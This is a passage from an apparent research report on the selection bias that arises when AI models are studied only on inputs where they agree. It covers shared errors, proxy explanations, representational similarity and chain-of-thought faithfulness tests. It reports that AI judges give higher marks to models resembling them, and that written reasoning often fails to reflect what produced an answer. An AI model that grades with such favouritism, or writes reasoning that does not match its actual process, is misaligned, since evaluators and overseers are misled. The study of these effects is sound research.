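When only the answers are available, CAPA assigns a probability of 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the others. Take two models that are each right on 900 of 1,000 four-option questions, both right on 855 and both wrong on 55. Their error consistency is 0.5 whether or not their wrong answers match, as in the middle column of the first section's table. Expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3 = 0.813. If their wrong answers match on a third of the 55 questions, observed agreement is 0.873 and CAPA is 0.32. If they match on 80% of them, observed agreement is 0.899 and CAPA is 0.46.

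Using probabilities helps when both models are almost evenly split between the same two options. If one gives A 51% and B 49%, and the other does the reverse, their top answers differ although their probabilities are almost the same. CAPA's observed agreement for that question is about 0.5, whereas comparing only the top answers would give 0. But it would also be 0.5 for two identical models evenly split between A and B, so a CAPA below 1 doesn't prove that two models differ.

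Like error consistency, CAPA can be positive merely because a test mixes easy and hard questions. It can also be positive because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, which fits the result on Helm. They also found that when one model grades another without an answer key, it gives higher marks to models that resemble it. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Across nine judges, similarity was still linked to higher marks after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A grader that shares a model's mistake marks it as correct, much as selecting inputs on which models agree keeps their shared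 mistakes in the sample.

### When two models accept the same false claim

Gorbett and colleagues studied agreement on true-or-false claims. Their formula for shared errors, given earlier, adds the overlap expected from independent errors, *e*₁*e*₂, to the extra overlap from correlation, *r* × √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)). Suppose two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims, and the correlation *r* between their errors is 0.3. The first term is 0.005 and the second is 0.3 × 0.065 = 0.020. Both models would accept about 25 of 1,000 false claims, compared with 5 if their errors were independent.

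Correlation increases shared errors proportionally less when models are weak. If two models each wrongly accept 30% of false claims and *r* is again 0.3, they share 153 errors per 1,000 false claims, compared with 90 if their errors were independent. But when both models are accurate, a small correlation can account for most of their shared errors.

The study covered 15 open models, from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five datasets. The models judged each claim without any written reasoning. They said "yes" too readily, so the researchers raised the threshold for a "yes" until each model accepted as many claims as a *probe* did. The probe was a simple classifier that used a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim was true. On three datasets, covering reading comprehension, inference and film reviews, 8% to 37% of the claims accepted by both models in a typical pair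 were false. On a fourth dataset, of simple factual statements, the figure was below 3%.

Exactly one claim in each pair was true, so models that accepted claims at random would have been wrong at least half the time. The 37% figure is therefore only somewhat better than chance. It applies to open models that couldn't reason before answering, and frontier models that can reason first would probably do better.

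The pairs also reveal some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they share at least one mistake. On the same three datasets, this check proved that at least 2% to 11% of the jointly accepted claims were false. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

#### Choosing models from different families

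Researchers often try to avoid shared mistakes by comparing models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes rather than the models' own answers. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, and the models' error rates account for the rest. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether the two models are in the same family.

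Written answers show a similar pattern. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between three Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from different companies. The correlation was 0.16 lower between the Qwen models than between repeated answers from one model, but only a further 0.05 lower between models from different companies.

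### Does adding more models remove shared mistakes?

Requiring more models to agree may remove fewer shared errors than the correlations between pairs of models suggest. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2.1%.

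Chen shows that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often three or more models fail together. Two groups of models can have the same accuracies and the same pairwise correlations but different rates of joint failure. Joint failures can stay common if a test contains some questions that every model gets wrong.

In this invented example, 5% of four-option questions are traps on which every model chooses the same wrong option. On the rest, each model is right 80% of the time, and the models' errors are independent of one another.

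| Number of models that must agree | All right | All choose the same wrong option | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.8% | 6.3% | 9% |
| 5 | 31.1% | 5.0% | 14% |
| 10 | 10.2% | 5.0% | 33% |

Requiring another model to agree removes some of the ordinary questions but none of the traps, so the agreed answers become less reliable. The effect is weaker with real models because their successes overlap much more than in this example, as they did for the 13 image networks. Still, a stricter agreement rule doesn't necessarily make the agreed answers more reliable.

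Chen's count includes questions that an agreement requirement would discard because the models gave different wrong answers. Of the 79 GPQA questions, there were 10 that every model failed when the models had to write their own answers, and essentially none when they had options to choose from. With dozens of models choosing among four options, at least one is almost certain to be right, if only by luck. But having few options makes two wrong answers more likely to match. A researcher who keeps the questions on which two models agree can therefore keep more shared mistakes from a multiple-choice test, even though it has fewer questions that every model fails.

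### How much does agreement raise the odds of being right?

Agreement is evidence of correctness when the second model is more likely to match a right answer than a wrong one. The rule for updating the odds is

odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of matching a right answer / chance of matching a wrong answer).

Suppose a frontier model is right 90% of the time, so the odds that it is right are 9 to 1. Suppose also that a small model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the frontier model is right, and that when both are wrong they choose the same option 60% of the time. The small model then agrees with the frontier model 70% of the time when the frontier model is right and 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of the time when it is wrong. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.18 ≈ 3.9, to 35 to 1, so the frontier model is right on 97% of the questions where the two agree.

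On harder questions, agreement can be evidence *against* an answer because of the threshold effect described earlier. If the small model is right only 30% of the time, agreement lowers the odds that the answer is correct by about 30%.

In most real tests, agreement raises the odds that an answer is correct. Liu gave the same questions to Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and compared how often their most common answer was correct on all questions with how often it was correct when all four agreed. Some of the figures below are calculated from the published percentages.

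| | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which all four agree | 85% | 13% | 48% |
| Accuracy of the most common answer, all questions | 95.6% | 36.9% | 45.8% |
| Accuracy when all four agree | 99.5% | 76.9% | 70.2% |
| Increase in the odds of being right | about 10 times | about 6 times | about 3 times |
| Share of right answers kept | 88% | 27% | 74% |
| Share of wrong answers kept | 9% | 5% | 26% |

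MMLU-Pro is a broad knowledge test on which most questions have ten options. The last two rows show how the agreement requirement filters the most common answers. On every test, it keeps a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones, so the questions the models agree on are easier for them than the full set. But on MMLU-Pro, it keeps about a quarter of the wrong answers, and 30% of the agreed answers are wrong.

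The accuracies on GPQA and MMLU-Pro are surprisingly low for models of this strength. By comparison, Chen's best model scored about 91% on the 79 GPQA questions when it had the answer options. The odds may therefore increase by a different amount on other tests. The figures for wrong answers on mathematics are also uncertain because they rest on about two problems, and a separate count in Liu's paper found no shared errors on mathematics.

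Agreement is also a sign of correctness in programming. Liu counted two programs as agreeing if they produced the same outputs on a set of inputs. When all the models' programs agreed, they passed a separate set of tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when they didn't all agree.

In Ding's comparison, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer as each Claude model on 48% to 63% of the 46 questions. The number of matching mistakes implies that 20% to 45% of those shared answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 was wrong on about half of GPQA overall, so its answers were more reliable when a Claude model agreed, but still not reliable enough to trust.

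A single strong model can be more reliable than agreement among many. The most common answer among the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the Colombian law questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but often more models gave the same wrong answer than gave the right one.

### Hard questions in the agreed set

Most inputs on which models agree are easy, but an important minority are not. Models also agree on some of the hardest questions, and on some faulty ones, because they make the same mistake. On the easiest tests, these shared mistakes can account for much of the remaining error. The four models' most common answer was wrong on 2.7% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 1.4%. Requiring agreement would therefore keep about half of the problems that the group got wrong.

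Some answers graded as shared mistakes are also correct. Liu examined the six GPQA questions on which all four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In two cases, the answer was correct but in a format the grading program didn't recognise. In another, the models gave an energy per mole where the answer key wanted it per gram. The other three included a physics problem that all four models set up in the same wrong way. A researcher studying how models reason would need to treat these cases differently, but an agreement filter keeps them all.

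Asking the models the same questions again wouldn't reliably expose shared mistakes either. In Ding's comparison, when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, on average 84% to 93% of GPT-4.1's repeated answers to those questions were the same, as were 70% to 87% of the Claude models'.

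## Do models that give the same answer reach it in the same way?

Two models that give the same answer often do so for similar reasons, but not often enough for researchers to assume it. In one experiment, two language models relied on clearly different words in about a third to a half of the items that both got right. The assumption matters most in studies of a *proxy model*, a cheaper or more open model that researchers study in place of the one they want to understand. Equal accuracy on the inputs where the models agree isn't evidence for the assumption, because selecting those inputs guarantees equal accuracy. Researchers can get better evidence by altering the inputs or looking inside the models.

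### Explaining an expensive model with a cheap one

The most direct case is the method behind the opening example of this report's first section, which Liu and colleagues tested on 12 language models. It builds on LIME, a popular way to find out which words in an input led a model to its answer. LIME removes random words to make many altered versions of the input, 1,000 in this case, and records the model's response to each. It then fits a simple formula to those responses:

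score for an answer = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + …,

where *z*₁ is 1 if the first word is present and 0 if it is missing, *z*₂ does the same for the second word, and so on. The weights are the explanation. A large positive weight means that the word pushed the model towards that answer.

*Fidelity* is how well an explanation predicts what the model does on altered versions of the input. Liu and colleagues measure it as the share of altered versions for which the formula gives the same answer as the model.

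Explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers this way takes 50,000 queries and costs over $100. A cheaper option is a *proxy explanation*, in which the researcher runs LIME on a small model and uses the resulting weights to explain the large one. The fidelity of a proxy explanation is how well it predicts the large model's answers.

Two checks decide when a user can rely on proxy explanations. The first happens once per task. The researchers draw inputs on which the two models agree, explain each input with both models, and calculate

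*d* = (fidelity of the proxy explanation) − 0.9 × (fidelity of the large model's own explanation).

If the proxy explanation has a fidelity of 80% and the large model's own explanation has 86%, *d* is 0.80 − 0.774 = 0.026. The researchers keep drawing inputs until a 99% confidence interval for the average of *d* lies entirely above or below zero, or until they have used 50 inputs. The small model passes only if the interval lies above zero.

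The second check applies to each new input. If the models give the same answer, the user gets the proxy explanation; otherwise, the user pays for an explanation from the large model.

Proxy explanations reached over 90% of the fidelity of the large models' own explanations and cut costs by 88.2%. The first check rarely passed a small model that it should have rejected, with an average precision of 98.9%, and the few models it wrongly passed still reached more than 89% of the large model's fidelity. With LIME, however, it also rejected 20% to 24% of the small models that were good enough.

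Both checks use only inputs on which the models agree, so neither tests how well a proxy explanation works where they disagree. The first check also doesn't account for the retention share. If two models agreed on only 100 of 1,000 questions, the small model could pass based on 50 of those 100.

In practice, agreement was much higher than that. The best locally run proxy for GPT-4o saved about 82% of the cost on MMLU and 93% on a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative. The user pays full price whenever the models disagree, so if every input costs about the same to explain, the proxy must have agreed with GPT-4o on at least roughly those shares of the inputs.

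#### How much fidelity rises on agreed inputs

Liu and colleagues also measured fidelity on all the questions, including those on which the models disagreed. The selection bias is the fidelity on agreed questions minus the fidelity on all questions. The table shows this bias for LIME on two high-school subjects from MMLU.

| Subject | Small model | Model explained | Fidelity, all questions | Fidelity, agreed questions | Selection bias (points) |
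|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Qwen 0.5B | GPT-4o | 49.5% | 69.4% | +19.8 |
| Chemistry | Qwen 7B | GPT-4o | 58.6% | 73.4% | +14.8 |
| Chemistry | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B | 71.0% | 77.2% | +6.2 |
| Computer science | Qwen 0.5B | GPT-4o | 57.6% | 70.2% | +12.6 |
| Computer science | Qwen 7B | GPT-4o | 76.4% | 78.8% | +2.4 |
| Computer science | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B | 79.5% | 82.3% | +2.7 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model in computer science, the bias is smaller than the fidelity figures' margins of error of about 4 points. In chemistry it is large, at least when the model explained is GPT-4o. Much of it probably arises because the two models answered the original question differently. If the small model answers B and GPT-4o answers C, an explanation of the small model will predict B for most altered versions of the question, while GPT-4o will still answer C to many of them.

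These figures also imply that Qwen 7B and GPT-4o agreed on at most 80% of the chemistry questions (58.6/73.4), a limit they would reach only if the proxy explanations had a fidelity of zero on every discarded question. If the models agreed on 70%, the average fidelity on the discarded questions would be about 24%, roughly what guessing among four options would achieve.

The results also differed between subjects, despite the headline figure of over 90%. On all the questions, Qwen 72B's explanations of its own answers had a fidelity of 90.1% in chemistry and 89.0% in computer science. On the questions where the models agreed, proxy explanations from Qwen 7B reached only 86% of the chemistry figure, but 92% of the computer science figure.

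### High fidelity without shared reasons

An explanation can have high fidelity without identifying any important words. Suppose GPT-4o answers B to a question and still answers B to 850 of the 1,000 altered versions. A formula that always predicts B would have a fidelity of 85%. An explanation of a small model that also answers B could have the same fidelity to GPT-4o even if the two models relied on different words. This is more likely on inputs where the models agree, because both start from the same answer.

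The smallest model in the study, Qwen 0.5B, appears to show this. On the sentiment test, LIME explanations of Qwen 0.5B predicted its own answers 98.8% of the time but GPT-4o mini's only 12.7% of the time, far worse than a coin toss. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with Kernel SHAP, which weights the altered versions differently. The rate at which Qwen 0.5B's explanations predicted each of the other 11 models' answers changed by no more than 0.04 percentage points. The simplest interpretation is that both methods produced formulas that nearly always gave the same answer, whatever words were present.

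Two practical tests give better evidence that proxy explanations pick out the right parts of an input. In the first, the researchers used explanations to choose which worked examples to delete from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its performance. On average over eight tasks, they could delete 60% of the examples using GPT-4o's own explanations, 55% using proxy explanations and 46% by deleting at random. Proxy explanations allowed 92% as much deletion as GPT-4o's own, but gave only about 65% as much improvement over random deletion.

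The second test was more convincing. The researchers added harmful examples to GPT-4o's prompts, then used explanations to find and remove them. On the sentiment task, GPT-4o's accuracy afterwards was 94.2% with its own explanations, 94.0% with proxy explanations and 87.1% with random deletion. Across this and two other tasks, proxy explanations achieved 93% to 97% of the improvement over random deletion that GPT-4o's own explanations did. Small and large models may well agree more closely about which examples are harmful than about which are unnecessary.

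### From single explanations to general claims

Liu and colleagues handle disagreements well, at least for their own purpose. When the models disagree, their method falls back on the large model, so no user receives an explanation from a small model that gave a different answer. They acknowledge that small and large models may match less well on tasks that need extreme reasoning ability, such as complex symbolic logic. More inputs would then go to the large model, and the savings would shrink. But these tasks matter most to someone studying how frontier models reason.

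A high-fidelity explanation is accurate for its own input, but that input may not be typical, so combining many such explanations into a claim about the model can mislead. Suppose a small model agrees with a frontier model on 800 of 1,000 questions, and the proxy explanations indicate that the last sentence of the question mattered most in 560 of those 800. A researcher could report that the frontier model relies mainly on the last sentence 70% of the time. But if the researcher never explained the other 200 answers, the true figure for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 56% to 76%, even if every proxy explanation is perfect.

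Even a correct explanation of this kind can also fail to show that two models reached the same answer differently. Both might depend heavily on the number 12 in a mathematics problem, one because it uses the number in a calculation and the other because it has memorized the problem. Deleting the number would change both answers, so LIME might give it the same weight in each model.

### Right answers based on different words

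Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested whether two models that both answer correctly rely on the same words. They were checking an assumption behind a popular way to stop models from learning shortcuts. Researchers first train a deliberately limited model that can do little more than use shortcuts, then give less weight to the training examples it gets right, assuming the main model would use the same shortcuts on them.

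The researchers compared their main model, a 2018 language model called BERT, with two limited models. One was a copy of BERT that saw only part of each item, as in the partial-input tests in the previous section. The other was a much smaller version of BERT that saw the whole item. The researchers used two datasets, MNLI and FEVER. MNLI tests natural language inference, like SNLI in the previous section. In FEVER, the model decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or isn't enough to judge.

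Amirkhani and Pilehvar kept only the items that both models classified correctly, which made up between 55% and 67% of the total, depending on the dataset and the limited model. They then removed one word (or piece of a word) at a time and measured how much each model's score for the correct answer fell. This gave each model a list of numbers for each item, one for each removal. They counted the two models as treating an item alike if their lists were similar enough.

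Two people judged 1,000 items from the same lists to decide what was similar enough. They agreed on about 90% of the items they both judged. The similarity score also matched their judgements well. An item they thought the models treated alike had a higher score than one of the other items 93% to 97% of the time.

In three of the four comparisons, the two models treated about a third of the items differently. On MNLI, the main model and the partial-input model both got 5,381 items right but treated 1,723 of them differently. In the fourth comparison, between the main model and the small version of BERT on FEVER, the share was close to half. Thackshanaramana also found a share close to a third for conventional prediction models, as described in the first section.

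In one MNLI item, the partial-input model seems to have detected a contradiction mainly from the word "never". The main model also used the phrase "never worked" in the second sentence and the word "worked" in the first, which is closer to comparing what the two sentences mean. The models differed less often when the correct answer was a contradiction, perhaps because negative words are strong clues, and more often when one sentence supported the other. A study of inputs on which models agree could therefore reach different conclusions about shared reasoning depending on the mix of correct answers among those inputs.

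The comparison with the partial-input model may understate the differences. It covered only the words that both models could see, so the main model could rely heavily on the part of an item that the partial-input model couldn't see and still count as treating the item the same way.

But a main model that treats an item differently from the limited model isn't necessarily reasoning properly. Amirkhani and Pilehvar point out that it may use a different shortcut. Some of the difference could also come from chance in training, and comparing two copies of the main model trained from different random starting values would show how much. These models are old and small by today's standards, so the shares probably don't apply to a frontier model and its proxy. They do support the earlier point that a model doesn't necessarily use an available shortcut.

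### Two ways to add on a clock face

Removing words shows what a model responds to, but not the steps it takes. To study the steps, researchers often train very small networks on a task simple enough to analyse completely. A popular choice is addition on a clock face, where 5 + 9 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. The clock usually has a different number of hours, such as 59. That gives only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs of numbers, so any two networks that master the task agree on all of them. The retention share is then 100% and there is no selection bias, but the networks could still work in different ways.

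*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) describes two methods that networks can use to reach the same answer when adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. Both methods place each number at a point on a circle. In the Clock method, the network adds the two angles. On a 12-hour clock, 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°, so the sum is 420°. After a full turn, that leaves 60°, or 2 o'clock. In the Pizza method, the network adds the coordinates of the two points, which gives the direction of the point halfway between them. For 5 and 9, that direction is 210°, or 7 o'clock. Doubling it also gives 420°, so the answer is the same.

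The two methods leave different traces inside a network. If the angles are *A* and *B*, adding the coordinates gives

(cos *A* + cos *B*, sin *A* + sin *B*) = 2 cos((*A* − *B*)/2) × (cos((*A* + *B*)/2), sin((*A* + *B*)/2)).

The factor 2 cos((*A* − *B*)/2) makes the signal strongest when the two numbers are equal and weaker as they move apart. For 3 and 9, which are opposite each other, the halfway point is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. In the Clock method, the signal is equally strong for every pair. Zhong and colleagues used differences like this to classify their networks. They concluded that the method a network learned depended on its *attention*, the part that controls how much each part of the input affects the others. Networks that could adjust their attention learned the Clock method, while those with fixed, uniform attention learned the Pizza method.

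This became a well-known example of different processes behind identical answers, but it is now in doubt. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reanalysed one of the original Clock networks and one of the original Pizza networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They studied groups of related neurons together instead of interpreting each neuron separately. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in a group's activity, and plotting them produced the filled disc that the Pizza method predicts. Activity in the supposed Clock network was also strongest when the two numbers were close together.

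Some algebra explains the disc. According to the reply, a neuron in the first layer after attention computes roughly

cos(*A* + *s*) + cos(*B* + *t*),

where *s* and *t* are fixed offsets. If the offsets are equal, this becomes

cos *s* × (cos *A* + cos *B*) − sin *s* × (sin *A* + sin *B*).

Every neuron in the group then mixes the same two quantities, which are the coordinates in the Pizza method. If the offsets are unrelated, the group's activity depends on four quantities instead, the cosine and sine of each angle, and forms the surface of a doughnut. Neither case produces a Clock, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in the networks they studied.

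Their results still include one network design that produced the doughnut instead of the disc. It has no attention and joins the two inputs end to end. The researchers treat both shapes as members of one family, because flattening the doughnut in the right way gives the disc. But someone interested in how much information the network keeps about each number might reasonably call the shapes different.

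McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Pizza and Clock networks share a method at a higher level of description. They found that one group of neurons in a Pizza network favours answers about four apart, while other groups use different spacings. Together, the groups can single out one answer, much as the Chinese Remainder Theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders after several divisions. Clock networks narrow down the answer in the same way, though the details differ.

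The dispute therefore does not provide a clear example of two unrelated algorithms with the same outputs. But neither side could have settled it by comparing answers, because the answers were identical. Whether two models reach an answer "in the same way" also depends on the level of detail the researcher cares about, so a study that claims they do should specify that level.

### Where models represent inputs alike

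Researchers can't yet analyse a large model as completely as they can a network that adds two numbers, but they can compare the patterns of internal activity, or representations, that an input produces in different models. If the models' representations are more alike on some inputs than on others, studying only the inputs on which the models agree could distort estimates of how similar the models are.

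The most direct evidence comes from *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*. Its method rotates all the models' representations until they line up as closely as possible, then measures how similar they are for each new input. Among 21 image-recognition networks, the more often models gave an image the same label, right or wrong, the more similar their representations of it were. Representations were also more alike for typical members of a category.

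A link between labels and representations is expected in layers near the output, because a network computes its label from the representations there. Similarity tends to be higher where models agree, so its covariance with agreement is positive. By the formula for selection bias given earlier, a researcher who compares two models' representations only on inputs where they agree will overestimate how similar the representations are on the full set.

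The pattern held for different groups of networks. The images on which convolutional networks (an older design) had similar representations were largely the same ones on which transformers did, and this was also true of small and large networks. Scores from untrained networks were mostly unrelated to scores from trained ones, so the images and the networks' designs alone don't explain the pattern.

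For language models, the researchers used six-word sentences. The models' representations were most alike for descriptions of everyday scenes, such as people walking or sitting in a chair. They differed most for technical and biomedical statements, sentence fragments and text written to attract search engines. Models may therefore also differ in how they handle specialised questions, although representations of six-word sentences may reveal little about how models solve long problems.

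#### Sentences chosen for high or low agreement

In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024), Hosseini and colleagues used seven language models to choose one set of sentences that the models represented similarly and another that they represented differently. They then tested how well each model's representations predicted people's brain responses to the sentences. For five of the seven models, predictions were better on the first set.

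The two sets barely differed on standard linguistic measures, so the high-agreement sentences weren't simply easier on the surface. The results for six-word sentences were broadly consistent with this. Sentence probability was the best predictor of similar representations, but its correlation was only 0.19 after controlling for other properties, or less than 4% of the remaining variation. Word frequency hardly mattered. A researcher who matches agreed and discarded inputs on word frequency or similar measures may therefore miss most of what distinguishes them.

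*Barycentric alignment* also identifies a weakness in the earlier approach. Whether a sentence counts as high-agreement depends on the other sentences in the set, so changing the others could move it into the other category. The newer method gives each input its own score, though that score still depends on which models the researcher compares.

The newer work found little overlap between the images that models represented alike and the images that different people's brains represented alike. This need not conflict with the result of Hosseini and colleagues, who measured how well models predict brain responses on inputs where the models agree. The newer work instead compared models with one another and people with one another. It could have missed some overlap, because brain scans are noisy and its brain data came from only four people who had all seen the same 1,000 images.

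#### Why representations might converge

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that models with enough training data and capacity come to represent the world in the same way because they are all modelling the same reality. Remaining differences would then mostly be errors that better training removes. If all capable models did converge like this, it would matter less which one a researcher studied.

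Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, argue that this conclusion is premature. *Umwelt* is biologists' term for the part of the world an animal can sense and act on. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't, but human vision isn't faulty for missing them. Bosch and colleagues propose that systems develop similar representations to the extent that they share constraints such as data, goals and design. Most models in studies of convergence are convolutional networks or transformers trained on human photographs and writing, so their similarity may reflect how narrowly researchers have chosen them.

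The choice of inputs may also affect how similar models appear. Bosch and colleagues point to networks that predict brain responses well for natural scenes but fail for artificial images unlike their training data. They also cite work showing that carefully chosen inputs can expose differences between systems that look alike on ordinary inputs. Selecting inputs on which models agree can hide such differences.

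Their paper argues from existing studies, mostly of vision and brains, and doesn't rule out that some representations are universal. The two hypotheses often make similar predictions about a small language model and a frontier model, since both models are usually transformers trained on much of the same text. Their predictions differ when the models' training differs. If only the frontier model had practised extensively on hard problems, the Umwelt hypothesis suggests that it might develop useful representations with no equivalent in the small model. Those differences would be part of what the researcher wanted to explain.

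### Small models that respond like large ones

The strongest evidence in favour of proxy models doesn't depend on matching answers. *Small-to-Large Generalization* tested whether a change in training data affects small and large language models in the same way. The researchers trained models on ten collections of text. Six came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and the other four came from methods for choosing useful training data. They then checked whether the collections that gave a small model a low loss on a test did the same for a large model.

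The small models had 57 million parameters. The large models had 760 million and took 175 times as much computing power to train. Across the ten collections, the small models' losses generally correlated strongly with the large models' losses. This was true even on tests where the small models did no better than guessing, including HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, and COPA, which asks about causes and effects.

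A model's loss can be informative even when its answers are no better than random guesses, because loss is more sensitive than accuracy. If better training data raises the probability of the right continuation from 15% to 20%, the loss falls even though the model still chooses another option. If a small model guessed at random on four-option questions, a researcher who kept only the questions on which it agreed with a large model would discard about three-quarters of them. Yet on many of the discarded questions, the small model's loss might track the large model's very well.

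The correlation was weaker in some cases, particularly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test reading comprehension and factual knowledge. It dropped most for the smallest models, which had 40 million parameters. Losses were strongly correlated on most individual HellaSwag items, but this was less true of SQuAD. A small model can therefore predict a large one's average behaviour well but still predict its behaviour on a particular question poorly.

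Small models were also useful in practice. In one experiment, the researchers used image-recognition networks of different sizes to estimate how much each training image affected a large network's predictions. A perfect estimate would score 1. On ImageNet, the large network's own estimates scored 0.21 and those from networks up to 1,000 times smaller scored at least 0.19, so the small networks did almost as well, though all the estimates were poor. In another experiment, small language models chose training text for a larger one. The larger model benefited about as much as when a model of its own size made the choice, as long as the small models used at least about a quarter of its training compute.

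These results make it harder to argue that small models are too different from large ones to be informative. But the results concern how models respond to their training data, and similar responses could come from different internal processes. The correlation also used only ten collections, and a few that were bad for every model could make it look stronger. Even the larger language model was tiny compared with a frontier model, and none of the tests required a long chain of reasoning.

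## How does selecting inputs change measures of faithful reasoning?

Selecting inputs can make a model's written reasoning look more or less faithful, depending on the test. *Chain of thought* is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, and *faithfulness* is the degree to which that reasoning reflects what produced the answer. The evidence is indirect because the closest studies select questions that one model answers correctly, or answers the same way with and without written reasoning, rather than questions on which two different models agree.

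### How researchers test written reasoning

Most tests of faithful reasoning change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes too. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test that cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and asks the model to answer from what is left. If the answer stops changing after the third of eight sentences, the model was probably already going to give that answer when it wrote the other five. The test shows when the answer settled, but not whether the reasoning is faithful, because those five sentences could still accurately describe how the model decided.

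Researchers also replace the whole chain with filler such as three dots, or insert a mistake into one step. The weakness of these edits is that deleting a fact from the text may not remove it from the model's parameters, so the model may still use it. *Unlearning* is meant to avoid this problem by training a copy of the model until it is less likely to produce the step.

Another kind of test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

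### Why easy questions often survive the tests

Someone who knows that 7 × 8 = 56 can write out a derivation, but would give the same answer if the derivation were missing or wrong. Language models seem to behave similarly. Boppana and colleagues, cited in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), found from models' internal activity that models settle on the answer to an easy problem well before their visible reasoning ends. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) argues that reasoning is also largely superfluous on datasets that a model may have seen in training.

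In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) measured how the effect of a reasoning mistake varies with difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B, an open model, followed the error to a wrong answer. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

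| Dataset | Accuracy before the edit | Wrong answers after one corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers changed numbers and operations in GSM8K but inserted false statements in the other two, so they also tested the missing combinations. False statements led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of GSM8K cases, while changed numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard's multi-step arithmetic. Difficulty mattered much more than the type of error. The pattern was weaker in a small DeepSeek model trained specifically to reason, which generally resisted errors better.

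If a model keeps its answer after its reasoning is edited to include a mistake, it may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Jia and Mu used an AI judge to tell these cases apart, but the share of unchanged answers it attributed to the model ignoring the mistake ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the judge's instructions. A model that follows the mistake on a hard question may be too weak to spot it. How often answers change is therefore better evidence of how easily a mistake spreads than of how much the original answer depended on the reasoning.

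### Selecting the questions a model gets right

Pan and Pan measured how a score changes when researchers keep only correctly answered questions. They used arithmetic problems in which later steps depend on earlier ones. A simple problem of this kind might be:

- Step 1: 4 + 5
- Step 2: step 1 × 2
- Step 3: step 2 − 3

The answer is 15. The edited version changes the value of step 2 to 12, which makes the new answer 9. *Compliance* is the share of edited problems for which the model gives the new correct answer. A program calculates that answer for every problem, so the researchers could score compliance whether or not the model had solved the original.

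The results for GLM-5.3, the model they tested most, fall into four groups:

| | Right on the edited version | Wrong on the edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 299 | 216 |
| Wrong on the original | 208 | 277 |

Compliance was 50.7% (507/1,000) over all problems and 58.1% (299/515) on the problems that GLM-5.3 had solved. Keeping only correct answers raised measured compliance by 7.4 percentage points. The gap was also positive for the other three models, but it was not significant for two of them.

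| Model | Problems | Accuracy | Compliance, all problems | Compliance, solved problems | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | +7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | +6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | +2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | +1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

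The odds of getting the edited version right were 1.7 times as high when the model had solved the original (pooled odds ratio 1.70). The link remained significant without GLM-5.3 (p = 0.025). Two further models solved every original problem, so their gap had to be zero.

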